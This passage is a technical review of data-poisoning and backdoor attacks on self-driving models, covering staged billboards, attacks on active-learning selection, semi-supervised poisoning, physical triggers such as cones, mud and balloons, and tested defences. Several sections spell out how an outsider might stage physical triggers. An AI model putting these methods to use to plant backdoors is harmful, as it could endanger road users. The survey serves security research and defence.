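No published study seems to have replicated the billboard attack, either on a real road or with a current driving model. Later studies have planted correlations digitally, which adds to the evidence on whether models learn them but doesn't test whether an attacker could stage them physically.

The closest study is *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, by Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025). They studied behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to drive by copying recorded actions, in a simple racing game with five possible actions. They added a 3 × 3 pixel red square to 5% of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, without changing the recorded actions. The resulting model accelerated in about 96% of images with the square, compared with 31% for a model trained on clean data.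 Its average score in normal play was 839, compared with 841 for the clean model.

The score stayed high until more than 70 to 80% of the acceleration images contained the square, and collapsed at 100%. This supports the suspicion that an attacker who poisons everything would be noticed. Timing also mattered. Showing the square at 100 random moments lowered the score only from 833 to 795, but showing it when the model had very high confidence in a different action lowered it to about −4,700. Kalra and colleagues found those moments by reading the model's outputs. A person at the roadside can't do that, but could make a fairly good guess by choosing a sharp bend.

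Planted cues also harm models that drive in CARLA. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) drew icons at the top of each image to show what the driver had done a moment earlier, with a red circle for braking and an arrow for steering. Even with a method designed to resist such cues, the driving score on familiar routes fell from 62.36% to 44.73%. The same study also tested a robot arm with irrelevant real objects placed in the background. With plain behavioural cloning, the robot lifted a carrot in one of ten attempts, down from five without them, while with the protected version it succeeded in seven in both conditions. Ten attempts per condition is a small sample, and the robot's surroundings were much simpler than a street, but the result is evidence that physical clutter can have the same kind of effect as edited images.

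End-to-end driving models, which turn camera images into driving commands with one network, are still prone to learning shortcuts. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls this an open challenge and questions whether adding language models has brought causal reasoning. *CausalVAD* (2026) notes that relying on the car's own past motion gives excellent results in tests on recorded drives, so these tests can reward a shortcut.

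This tendency may even weaken a billboard attack. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) summarises earlier work in which some planners hardly changed their output when the images were badly corrupted but reacted strongly to changes in the car's speed. A planner that relies so little on its cameras would probably also rely little on a billboard. This would not apply to a separate traffic-light classifier, whose only input is the image.

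Security researchers have assumed attackers with access to the training data. In *BADControl* (USENIX Security 2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues trigger their attack physically, for instance by speeding up and slowing down in front of the victim's car, but they plant it by tampering with data loggers in test vehicles or compromising outside data suppliers. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* likewise assumes an attacker who can directly insert correctly labelled laser scans, up to 40% of the training set.

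### Breaking the correlation

Remedies tested against accidental shortcuts would also apply to planted ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded where human drivers looked in CARLA and trained a driving model to concentrate on the same places. It scored about 8 points higher than plain cloning on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. A driver waiting at a light presumably looks mostly at the light, although an attacker could choose a picture that draws the eye. Few customers' cars record gaze precisely enough for this training.

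Gong and colleagues used a vision-language model instead of human gaze to pick out the objects relevant to each driving decision, and penalised the driving model for responding to anything else. That should work against a billboard several metres from the light. A ribbon on a signpost would be harder to exclude, because the method keeps a soft-edged area around each relevant object.

A developer can also audit a finished model. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing* flags any object that a planner relies on heavily but that could not physically affect the car's path, based on the object's distance in time, its position relative to the drivable road and whether it moves. This test would flag a billboard that the planner relied on heavily, but it would also flag a traffic light unless the auditors made an exception for objects that matter because of traffic rules.

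Changing the data addresses the cause more directly. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tested this on artificial images of four kinds of vehicle in four settings, such as towns and highways, where the setting was a misleading cue. Most standard methods failed almost completely. The two that did well were one that had exact outlines of the vehicles and the paper's own, which uses a small detector to find the vehicles. A developer could apply the idea to the billboards by randomly changing the pictures on the screens in its recordings, so that the cat appeared as often beside a green light as beside a red one.

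## An attack on the selection and labelling of new examples

In the billboard experiment, the developer trained on every image that the simulated car recorded near a traffic light. Labelling costs money, so real developers usually label only part of their new data, and often let the current model choose which part. Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021, *Double-Cross Attacks*) exploited that choice. They made images that the model selected for labelling, that people labelled correctly, and that planted a backdoor when the developer retrained the model. The attack needs digital access at several points, but a person at the roadside could carry out some of its steps without that access.

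### How a model chooses what to label

A classifier gives every possible label a probability. Labelling an image that the classifier already reads with 95% certainty teaches it little, so active learning sends annotators the images that the classifier is least sure about. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, describe three common scores. If *p*₁ is the highest probability and *p*₂ the second highest, the scores are:

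least confidence = 1 − *p*₁

margin = *p*₁ − *p*₂

entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, summed over all labels

When a model is uncertain, its least-confidence score and entropy are high and its margin is small. In the following invented example, a classifier with three sign classes receives three images of give-way signs (the entropy uses natural logarithms).

| Image | Give way | Stop | No entry | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
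|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Sign half hidden by a branch | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Sign covered in snow | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 1.07 |

If the developer can pay for only one label, the margin score selects the branch example, because the classifier rates two answers as almost equally likely. Least confidence and entropy select the snow example, where all three answers remain possible. None of the scores selects the clear sign.

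Some developers collect all their new images in a pool, rank them and label the top ones until the budget runs out. Others score each image as it arrives and keep every one that passes a threshold, with no limit on the number kept. A car that decides on the spot whether to save a clip uses a threshold in this way. A staged image that passes the threshold is then kept however the other images score. If the threshold keeps every image with a margin below 0.3, for example, both damaged signs would go to the annotators.

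*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, described the weakness before Double-Cross did. An attacker who adds images close to the point where the model switches from one answer to another can expect the model to select them for labelling, which, in the review's words, "plays right into the adversary's hands".

### The Double-Cross attack

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate the attack with a company that uses a classifier to block racist advertisements and retrains it on advertisements it classifies with low confidence. An attacker submits harmless advertisements with a faint pattern that lowers the classifier's confidence. Annotators correctly mark them as acceptable. After retraining, the classifier associates the pattern with acceptable advertisements, so the attacker can get a racist advertisement accepted by adding the pattern to it.

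The attacker doesn't know the model's design or parameters, but can send it images and see its outputs. In the grey-box setting, which is easier for the attacker, the outputs include probabilities, and the attacker knows which score the developer uses to select new examples. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the predicted label and doesn't know the score.

The researchers trained a second neural network, a generator, to make the pattern. They penalised patterns that were too strong, because annotators might notice them, and patterns that were too weak, because training could otherwise shrink the pattern to nothing. They also added a penalty for when the model was sure of its answer. In the grey-box setting, this penalty grew with the margin. In the black-box setting, where the attacker can't compute the margin, it applied whenever the model labelled the image correctly, on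 the assumption that a model is usually unsure about images it gets wrong. Training one generator took up to about 520,000 queries to the model.

The attacker then adds the finished pattern to photographs of the target class, such as Rottweilers, and submits them. Once the developer has retrained the model, the attacker can add the pattern to a photograph of something else, and the model will tend to classify it as a Rottweiler. Making the pattern brighter at this stage, when it no longer has to escape an annotator's notice, raised the success rate.

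The researchers tested the attack on three standard image collections. Accuracy on images without the pattern did not fall.

| Dataset | Images with the pattern | Share of test images with the pattern that the model misread as intended |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes | Less than 0.1% of the training images | Over 90% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes (black-box) | On average 28 per round, in a class of 5,000 | 67.7% |
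| SVHN, photographs of house numbers in 10 classes (black-box) | On average 283 per round, in a class of about 7,300 | 48.1% |

The ImageNet share is lower than the share of staged clips in the invented fleet example above, but it makes the attack look easier than it was. In one grey-box test with Rottweilers, up to 778 images carried the pattern, about 0.06% of all the training images. An average ImageNet class has only about 1,280 images, so the attacker supplied the equivalent of roughly 60% of a class. The CIFAR-10 result is more worrying in this respect, since 28 images were less than 0.6% of their class. In that test, the attacker sent images in each of 50 rounds of retraining.

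Repetition also helped on ImageNet, where two rounds with 256 patterned images each worked better than one round with 512. This suggests that an attacker staging a scene would do better to leave an object in place through several updates than to attract many cars on one day. Model size mattered less. The success rate on four CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 to 56 layers ranged from 64% to 82%, with no clear trend.

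### Whether annotators notice

Most poisoning experiments assume that annotators will give the right label. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested this in June 2020 on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial service that selects images by active learning and sends them to paid workers. They attacked their own model, so no other customer was affected.

The service's default rule sends an image to workers if its margin is below 0.5. All the patterned images met this condition, which is looser than the 0.3 threshold the researchers had used in their own experiments. They then had workers label 1,000 images, 210 of which carried a pattern. Three workers labelled each image as one of five classes or "unsure". The job took less than an hour.

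Workers gave patterned images the label the attacker wanted in 98.1% of cases and gave clean images the correct label in 99.1%. They never put a patterned image in a wrong class. The remaining answers were "unsure", all for images of crayfish.

Workers had the easy task of telling a dog from a camper van, and the instructions, which followed the service's guidelines, did not mention manipulated images. Annotators of driving data often draw precise boxes and may look more closely, but that would help mainly against a pattern that looks like a fault in the image. A ribbon on a post would look ordinary even under close inspection.

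### Other attacks on the selector

In the same year, Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, attacked a common shortcut for small datasets. The developer takes a large published network, leaves it unchanged as a feature extractor that turns each image into a list of numbers, and trains only a small classifier on those numbers. The attacker knows the extractor *f* but neither the classifier nor the selection method. For each image *x*, the attacker searches for a small change δ that minimises

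‖*f*(*x* + δ) − μ‖ + β‖δ‖

Here μ is a fixed list of numbers, in this case all zeros, and β sets how strongly the search favours small changes. The altered images still look like a bird, a horse or a dog to a person, but the classifier receives nearly identical numbers for all of them. Annotators correctly give them different labels, which the classifier can never learn to predict from such similar inputs. Its uncertainty therefore stays high, and it keeps selecting more of these images for labelling.

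In a test on a set of everyday photographs, clean images outnumbered the attacker's 500 by eight to one. The model selected 500 images for labelling, and all of them were the attacker's. Its accuracy was 34.7%, compared with 86.2% without the attack. With a slightly larger classifier on top, accuracy fell less, from 84.4% to 70.0%. Ordinary validation would catch such a drop, so this attack is more of a threat to the labelling budget than to the safety of a car.

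Zhi and colleagues returned to backdoors in August 2025. Their attacker had full access to the model, including its parameters. The researchers took three sets of small images and digitally corrupted each image until the model misread it, so the pool contained only images the model got wrong, much like the data from a fleet that uploads failures. The attacker added a faint wave pattern to 0.5% of the pool and repeatedly altered those images to raise their entropy. In each round, the model selected 1% of the pool for labelling.

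On CIFAR-10 with entropy as the selection score, the model picked 89.4% of the attacker's images in the first round, so they made up about 45% of the first batch despite being only 0.5% of the pool. After ten rounds, the model misclassified 43.7% of test images with the attacker's pattern as the attacker intended, compared with 16.4% under random selection. Including all the attacker's images in the training set from the start gave 46.0%, so poisoning the pool under entropy selection was almost as effective as having direct access to the training set. The highest success rate in any configuration was 94%, with more poisoned images.

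Selection by margin took in only 35.5% of the attacker's images, and the success rate was 30.0%. The attacker had optimised for entropy, and an image can have the highest entropy without having the smallest margin, as the snow-covered sign in the example shows.

The experiments have two limits that matter for driving. They took the true labels from the datasets, so they didn't test whether a human labeller would notice the pattern. The attack also stopped working when the attacker prepared the images on a different model from the one that selected them. Even models that perform about equally well are often unsure about different images, so an attacker who can't examine a manufacturer's model can't simply optimise images on a similar one.

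A master's thesis by Mendez (2025), *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, compared attacks made before and after the selection, using handwritten digits, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Adding the cue to images that the model had already selected consistently worked better, even when the attacker altered few images. This would require access to the process itself, for instance at a labelling contractor. An outsider has to act before the selection, which is therefore still an obstacle as well as an opportunity. Mendez also found that when the labels had to stay correct, success depended on how many images of the target class the model selected in each round. Such an attacker targeting give-way signs would need the developer to keep collecting images of them.

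### Labels from a program

Developers increasingly let programs assign labels. In the 2020 experiment, SageMaker sent the images with a small margin to workers for labelling, labelled the rest with the current model and added both groups to the training data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that an attacker could make images that the model confidently gives the wanted label, rather than images it is uncertain about, but they did not test this.

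*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) tests a related weakness. In semi-supervised learning, a developer labels a few images by hand and adds many unlabelled ones. During training, the model guesses labels for the unlabelled images and learns from those guesses. One method Carlini attacked accepts a guess once the model is 95% confident.

The attacker wants the model to misread one particular image, *x*\*, as a chosen class. The attacker takes an image *x*′ that the developer has labelled with that class and blends the two in small steps:

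*x*(α) = (1 − α)*x*′ + α*x*\*, with α rising from 0 to 1

The model quickly learns the correct label for the image at α = 0. The next image in the series looks almost the same, so the model gives it the same label, becomes confident and trains on it. The label then spreads along the series one image at a time. In one training run that Carlini tracked, the model had learned the start of the series after about ten passes through the data and gave the target the wrong label after about 80.

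On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts against the most accurate method, FixMatch, when blended images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data (about 50 images). Its average success rate over several methods and datasets was 67% at 0.1% and 91% at 0.5%. Each combination had only eight attempts because training is slow.

More accurate methods were easier to poison. The attack worked more than 80% of the time against the three newest methods and rarely against four older ones. Carlini suspects that better methods learn more from unlabelled data, including whatever an attacker has put there. More hand-made labels made some methods harder to poison. With 4,000 labelled images instead of 40, the attack succeeded against MixMatch in one of eight attempts instead of five, but it still succeeded against FixMatch in seven.

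Carlini's attack targets a single image and does not plant a cue. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023) extended the threat to backdoors, which they say are possible because nobody inspects the unlabelled data.

Automatic labelling of driving data usually differs from this design. The labelling program is often a larger model than the one in the car, and it can use a whole clip, including frames from after the car has come closer to an object. It doesn't learn from its own labels in the same training run, so a wrong label would not spread in the way Carlini describes. But if the developer later retrains the program on its own output, the two designs become more alike.

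Automatic labelling also removes the person who might have noticed something odd. This matters little for a clean-label attack, but more for an attack that depends on a wrong label, such as one using a printed stop sign on a wall, because the attacker has to fool only the labelling program.

### What a person at the roadside could do

The following table compares Double-Cross with a staged scene that uses the branch and ribbon from the earlier example.

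| Step | Double-Cross | Staged scene | Is digital access necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what the model finds hard | Up to 520,000 queries | Watch the fleet's cars, or guess from known weaknesses | No, but it helps a great deal |
| Get selected | A pattern that reduces the margin | A branch across the sign, or an event that makes drivers take over | No |
| Get the wanted label | Annotators overlook the pattern | Annotators correctly label a real sign | No |
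| Teach the cue | The same pattern in every image | A similar ribbon at many signs, filmed from changing distances and angles | Only for an exact pattern of pixels |
| Use the backdoor | Add a stronger pattern to any image | Tie a ribbon to another sign | No |

The queries are the hardest part to replace. Someone who owned a car of the right make could put objects in front of it and watch whether it reacted correctly, which is roughly the information the black-box attacker gets. At one trial a minute, day and night, 520,000 trials would take 361 days, and the manufacturer might update the model in the meantime. The researchers found that an attacker can stop much earlier and still plant the cue, but the pattern is then easier to see.

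Visibility is less of a problem in a staged road scene than in Double-Cross, where a single pattern has to make the model unsure, serve as the cue and escape the annotator's attention. In the staged scene, the branch gets the clip selected and the ribbon serves as the cue, and both can be in plain sight as long as they look ordinary.

A roadside attacker can also exploit an upload rule that saves a clip whenever the driver takes over, because the attacker can make a driver brake without knowing anything about the model. The finding that similar models are unsure about different images would not protect the developer against this attack.

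The developer would gain some protection if it ranked the uploaded clips again with a larger model on its servers. A scene that confused the car might not confuse the larger model, and the clip could then go unlabelled. But scenes in which the camera sees too little of a sign are probably hard for most models, and Zhi and colleagues tested only digitally corrupted images.

The attacker also loses precision because a ribbon's appearance varies with distance. The billboards' appearance did too, and they still worked, but they were much larger. None of the experiments described here tested a physical object made to attract an active-learning selector.

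### Why a safety search picks the same scenes

Under ISO 21448, engineers search for unknown conditions that lead to hazardous behaviour, while active learning searches for inputs about which the model is unsure. Both concentrate on the conditions in which the current model performs worst, so both help an attacker who can make it perform badly.

Field monitoring and uncertainty-based selection don't find exactly the same scenes. A model may be 99% confident that a photograph of a lorry on a billboard is a real lorry, so an uncertainty score would miss the image, but field monitoring would find it because the car braked. Conversely, a model that gives 0.50 to "give way" and 0.48 to "stop" may still answer correctly, so nothing dangerous happens and monitoring doesn't flag the scene, but the selector picks it for labelling. A developer that uses both methods collects both kinds of scene, and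 an attacker needs to produce only one kind. The black-box version of Double-Cross is the closest match to field monitoring, since its generator learns to make images that the model gets wrong.

A safety process also makes it harder to discard suspicious data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that filtering out anomalies works against active learning, because the unusual images are the ones the model needs. The ad-blocking company could accept that loss and delete a few odd images, but a carmaker that deleted recordings of missed give-way signs because they looked odd might be ignoring a real hazard. It can instead act on the hazard immediately, for example by restricting the function, and keep the recordings out of the training set until someone has checked where they came from.

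### Defences at the selection and labelling steps

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested one defence, adversarially robust training, which teaches a model to give the same answer when an image is changed slightly. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell from over 60% to between 15% and 23%, depending on the strength of the pattern. The robust model's accuracy on ordinary images was also lower, at 90% instead of 95%, and the strongest protection would have reduced it to 81%. The method protects against changes up to a set size, so it would probably do little against a staged scene, where a ribbon or a billboard changes many pixels by a large amount.

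Another defence is to make the selection less predictable. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) found that a developer could defeat attacks on active learning by not always choosing the most uncertain example, and that this hardly reduced the accuracy or efficiency of learning. Zhi and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several scores, but did not test this.

Mixing in random images may help less against a backdoor that needs few examples. If the developer in the 2025 experiment had chosen half of each batch at random and half by entropy, the entropy half would still have covered 5% of the pool over ten rounds. That is ten times the number of poisoned images, so most of the poisoned images could still have been selected. Mixing different scores looks more promising, because the images that Zhi and colleagues had optimised for entropy did poorly under the margin score. However, an image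 of a branch across a sign might score highly on every measure.

Mendez describes a method that combines uncertainty with density (how many similar images the data contains) and avoids isolated images, which an attacker may have designed. Its developers report up to 24.4% better robustness than existing methods. In a fleet, however, the method may also avoid rare and dangerous scenes, because they are isolated too.

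When labels are assigned automatically, Carlini proposed finding poisoned images by examining how the model's training unfolds, and in his experiments this separated all the poisoned images from the clean ones. He was looking for chains of blended images, but staged scenes need not form one.

Müller and Böttinger found that their attack stopped working completely when the developer also retrained the feature extractor, which then learned to tell the altered images apart. Retraining it requires many labelled images and more computing power, both of which a large carmaker has. But in the billboard experiment, retraining the whole network made the attack stronger than retraining only the last layers did, because the billboards exploit what a network can newly learn. A developer who retrains everything to prevent the collision attack, which depends on a fixed network, therefore makes the billboard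 attack easier.

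## Backdoors triggered by ordinary roadside objects

A backdoor's trigger can be a real object, such as a traffic cone or a balloon, instead of a pattern of pixels. Researchers have planted such backdoors in models that detect lanes, predict the movements of other cars or choose a car's path. In the studies with published counts, poisoning between 0.5% and 10% of the training data was enough to plant the backdoor. But in nearly all of these experiments, the attacker edited image files or labels, which a person at the roadside can't do.

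### Two traffic cones and a lane detector

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, describe their attack as the first physical backdoor against lane detection, which finds lane boundaries in camera images so that a car can follow them. Their trigger was two traffic cones placed close together in the neighbouring lane, near the boundary, one standing and one on its side. They found no such arrangement in the common traffic datasets they inspected, so the backdoor was unlikely to activate around ordinary cones.

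They digitally inserted the cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 annotated training images in TuSimple, a public dataset, and redrew a lane boundary in each of those images so that it led the wrong way. They then trained four lane detectors of different designs on the poisoned set. The table gives the average angle between the directions of the true lane and the detected lane on 50 test images with the cones.

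| Poisoned training images | SCNN | LaneATT | UltraFast | PolyLaneNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2° | 0.9° | 0.8° | 3.1° |
| 20 (0.55%) | 22.3° | 24.6° | 15.8° | 23.4° |
| 100 (2.8%) | 24.6° | 25.4° | 20.8° | 24.6° |

On images without the cones, the poisoned models were off by 0.5° to 2.8°, about as much as clean ones.

Anyone who examines a poisoned image from this version can see that the boundary is wrong. In a second version, the annotations look correct because the attack exploits the step in which developers shrink images before training. Han and colleagues slightly altered the pixels of a picture of a right-hand bend so that shrinking turned it into a left-hand bend with cones. The full-size picture looked unchanged, so an annotator would correctly label it as a right-hand bend, but the network would receive the left-hand bend with cones under that label. The researchers prepared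 images in this way from 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends, and the cones then shifted the detected direction by 21° to 35°.

Han and colleagues also tested the backdoored models on a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. The ground vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and hit the trees beside the road. This seems to be the only attack that Fernández Llorca and colleagues listed as having reached a test vehicle. Han and colleagues provide example images and videos of the drives but no success rate over repeated runs.

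### Mud and cones on real photographs

A cone's apparent size and shape change as a car approaches. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore used shapeless spots of mud, on the road or the lens, as the trigger in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024). They report a success rate about 25% higher on average than earlier attacks achieved.

Liao, Cao and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese carmaker Changan, used an image generator to add a small patch of mud or a cone to training images (*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, 2025). They also altered the labels so that the lanes vanished, turned by 9° or moved sideways by 60 pixels. They poisoned 10% of the images in two datasets. With mud as the trigger, the attack's average success rate on the four detectors ranged from 67% to 76% on CULane (busy city streets) and from 81%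 to 95% on TuSimple (highways). Accuracy on clean images fell by about three percentage points at most.

Their software placed the mud where the model was most sensitive to it, which requires a model of the same design. Placing it at random on the road lowered the attack's success rate by only one to eight points on the two detectors they compared, so an attacker who couldn't examine the model would lose little by random placement.

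Liao and colleagues then photographed real cones of two kinds on four closed roads, by day and by night. On 100 of these photographs, the attack that moves the lanes sideways succeeded 57% of the time. Simulated rain, blur or occlusion lowered the rate to 45–49%. The researchers consider a drop from the digital results natural because they had not trained the model on images from these roads. They did not test the detector while it steered a car.

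### Other road users as triggers

A self-driving car learns to predict where nearby vehicles will go by training on recordings, with the path each vehicle actually took as the correct answer. Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, poisoned a prediction model called Autobot, trained on 32,186 examples from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. In 5% of the examples, they inserted a braking car at a certain position and changed the target vehicle's later path so that it braked too. When the trigger was present, the model's predictions were on average 6.7 metres from the vehicle's true path, compared with 3.5 metres normally. The error without the trigger rose by less than a metre. The attack worked even when the braking car was behind the target vehicle and should not have influenced it.

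*Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) describes a backdoor that a single car can trigger. In the poisoned samples, the vehicle nearest to the self-driving car makes a particular, natural-looking movement and then follows a malicious path, such as turning towards the self-driving car. The trained model mispredicts the path of any car that repeats the movement.

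*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on five driving agents that choose the car's steering and speed. The agents learn from recorded actions and rewards, and Chen and colleagues tested them in a simulator. In one example, the victim suddenly turns left when two cars overtake it at the same time. At first, a single overtaking car could also set off the turn. The researchers reduced such false triggers by adding training examples in which the agent drove normally after similar manoeuvres. They assume the attacker is a dishonest annotation company that can rewrite the recorded actions and rewards.

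*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, June 2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts the next camera frames. A second model plans the car's path from this prediction. The attack inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into four consecutive frames of a clip and left the next four frames as recorded, without the rider. The world model learned to predict that such a rider disappears. The table shows the results when a rider was present in all four input frames.

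| Poisoned share of training clips | Rider missing from all predicted frames | Rider missing and planner drives on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 86.2% |

The researchers list only 14 and 28 validation clips with the rider for the two poisoned settings, so the percentages may rest on few cases. They used only recorded clips, so no real or simulated car acted on the planner's output.

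On clean data, the poisoned models did slightly better than the model Shuai and colleagues fine-tuned without poison. At a 5% poisoning rate, the planned paths had an error score of 33.8, compared with 37.2 for the unpoisoned model, and the generated images were closer to real ones. A developer choosing between the two by these measures would have installed the poisoned model.

### Balloons, mugs and reflective surfaces

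Some driving systems use vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) describes one that accelerates suddenly when it sees a red balloon. In real-world data, the attack succeeded in 92% of cases, and the model accelerated without the balloon in 0.3%. The attackers wrote the dangerous answers into the training data, but they also controlled the fine-tuning, which goes beyond poisoning. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti with a text trigger in another language. Someone at the roadside could paint the graffiti but probably couldn't enter the text.

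Object detectors have similar weaknesses. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is the spatial relation between objects. It makes a person go undetected or appear as a stop sign, with success rates above 98% for a single trigger. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as the trigger in general object detection and trains on the mug at many sizes, positions and viewing angles so that the backdoor works at any distance. A fleet would collect this variety automatically, because every passing car films an object from far away and then from close up. In *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), the trigger is a printed pattern on the road or on the back of a car, so it is physical but not an ordinary object.

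Lidar does not record colour, so a trigger for it has to differ in shape or reflectivity. Earlier physical triggers for lidar often returned too few laser points to work at different angles and distances. *MOBA* (2025) selects a trigger by how its material reflects laser light. With the trigger present, the detector draws undersized boxes around vehicles or misses them.

### Where the labels come from

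An outsider's chances of copying these attacks depend on how the victim's training data is labelled. In lane detection, annotators draw the boundaries they see, and a pair of cones won't make them draw a right-hand bend as a left-hand one. Han and colleagues' version with correct annotations requires manipulating image files, so it is no easier for an outsider to stage than their version with false annotations.

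A staged version would pair the cones with bends in one direction and leave the road markings and labels unchanged. The markings would then predict the label as well as the cones do, and they take up more of the image. In the billboard experiment, a planted cue worked with correct labels, but the billboards were much larger than the traffic lights beside them. Two small cones would probably produce a weaker association.

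To use a balloon as the trigger in a model that learns from what drivers did, an attacker needs recordings of drivers accelerating near balloons, and drivers have no reason to do that.

Trajectory prediction is easier for an outsider to poison, because the label is what the other cars did next. Messaoud and colleagues note that an attacker could record their own driving as both the trigger and the response. The single-car attack seems easiest to stage, since one driver could perform both parts in front of a fleet's cars. At a poisoning rate of 5%, though, they altered about 1,600 examples, and an attacker would have to perform the manoeuvre often enough to produce a similar effect without anyone noticing.

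The world model's labels are also recorded, since the later frames show what happened. Shuai and colleagues left these labels unaltered, but their rider was never on the road. A real rider can leave the picture only by turning off or passing behind something, and the later frames would show the side street or the parked van. The model might then correctly learn that riders disappear behind vans.

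None of these experiments on driving models seems to combine a real object filmed where it stood, correct labels and unaltered files. The evidence for a staged attack therefore comes from experiments that each reproduce only some of these conditions.

### How much poisoned data the attacks need

The experiments with published counts differ widely in the amount of poisoned data they used:

| Experiment | Training examples | Poisoned examples | Share | Result with the trigger |
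|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, false annotations | 3,626 | 20 | 0.55% | Direction off by 16° to 25° |
| Shuai and colleagues | About 34,000 per training pass | 853 per pass | 2.5% | Rider missing and planner drives on in 70% of cases |
| Messaoud and colleagues | 32,186 | About 1,600 | 5% | Average error of 6.7 metres instead of 3.5 |
| Liao and colleagues, TuSimple | About 3,600 | About 360 | 10% | Success of 81% to 95% |
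| Liao and colleagues, CULane | About 88,000 | About 8,800 | 10% | Success of 67% to 76% |

The researchers chose these amounts, and the attacks may work with less. Han and colleagues got nearly the full effect from 20 images, the fewest they tested, so their attack might work with fewer.

For a fleet, it matters whether an attacker needs a certain share of the training data or a certain number of examples. The invented fleet example had 100 staged clips in a training set of 105,000. That is five times as many as the 20 images in the cone experiment, but only about a sixth of their share. If the attack depends on the share, the attacker would need roughly 580 clips in that training set and 5,500 in a set of a million, whereas 20 might be enough in both if it depends on the number.

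None of these experiments settles the question, because none added clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. Liao and colleagues came closest by using two datasets of different sizes, but they poisoned 10% of the images in each. CULane contained about 24 times as many poisoned images as TuSimple, yet the attack worked less well on it, which they attribute to its more varied city scenes. The result shows that a large number of poisoned images does not guarantee a strong backdoor, but it can't separate the effect of dataset size from that of variety.

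In experiments outside driving, Yang and colleagues found that one to three altered images were enough to create a weak association. This gives some reason to think that a small number of altered images can matter in a large training set.

The results of Messaoud and colleagues suggest that a large dataset could also protect a developer in another way. When the trigger was just a car at a certain distance ahead or behind, the model learned it poorly at a poisoning rate of 10%, and at 30% its error on normal data rose. The researchers think this was because the clean data was full of cars in the same position whose neighbours did not brake. Clean examples that contain the trigger do more than dilute the poisoned ones, because they contradict the planted association.

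If a standing cone beside a fallen one appeared by chance in one of every 100,000 clips, a dataset of 3,626 images would probably contain none. A fleet's dataset of ten million clips would contain about 100, all with correctly drawn lanes, which equals the largest number of poisoned images that Han and colleagues used. An attacker could choose a rarer object, but rare objects are easier for a reviewer to notice.

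### Which defences found the backdoors

Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed most of these backdoors, but researchers also tried defences designed to find or remove them:

| Defence | Tested against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning, which removes parts of the network | Cones (Han and colleagues), mud (Liao and colleagues) | Failed unless it ruined normal performance |
| Retraining the poisoned model on clean data for 50 rounds | Mud | Success fell from 74% to 64% |
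| Three detectors of edited images | Mud | Flagged less than 3% of poisoned images |
| A vision-language model asked to find anomalies | Cones and mud | Flagged 6% and 3% |
| Median filtering, which smooths pixels | Images that change when shrunk | The trigger remained |
| Counting predicted paths that leave the road | A braking car that makes the model predict a curve | Rose from 5% to 9% of predictions at a 10% poisoning rate |
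| The same count | A braking car that makes the model predict braking | No increase |
| Grouping similar paths for manual inspection | Both predicted responses | Fewer than 200 samples to inspect |

In the most drastic pruning test, Liao and colleagues removed 400 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The attack's success rate fell to 16%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 21%. Two well-known defences, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, did not apply to lane detection because they need a model that chooses among classes.

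Detectors of edited images would not catch a staged scene, because nobody has edited the file. The check for predictions that leave the road tests the planted behaviour rather than the trigger, so it could also work against staged data, but only if the planted behaviour is physically implausible. It would miss unnecessary braking, for example, because the car stays on the road.

Manual inspection looks more promising, although its advantage depends on the poisoning rate. Messaoud and colleagues calculated that inspecting fewer than 200 of about 9,000 samples, drawn from groups of similar paths, gives a 99% chance of including an altered one, even at a rate of 5%. A random sample of 90 would give the same chance, so the main benefit of grouping is probably that an inspector sees similar cases side by side. At a rate of 0.1%, a random sample would need about 4,600 examples, and the researchers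 did not test grouping at so low a rate. They also assume that a person recognises an altered path on sight, but a staged manoeuvre that a real car drove might look normal.

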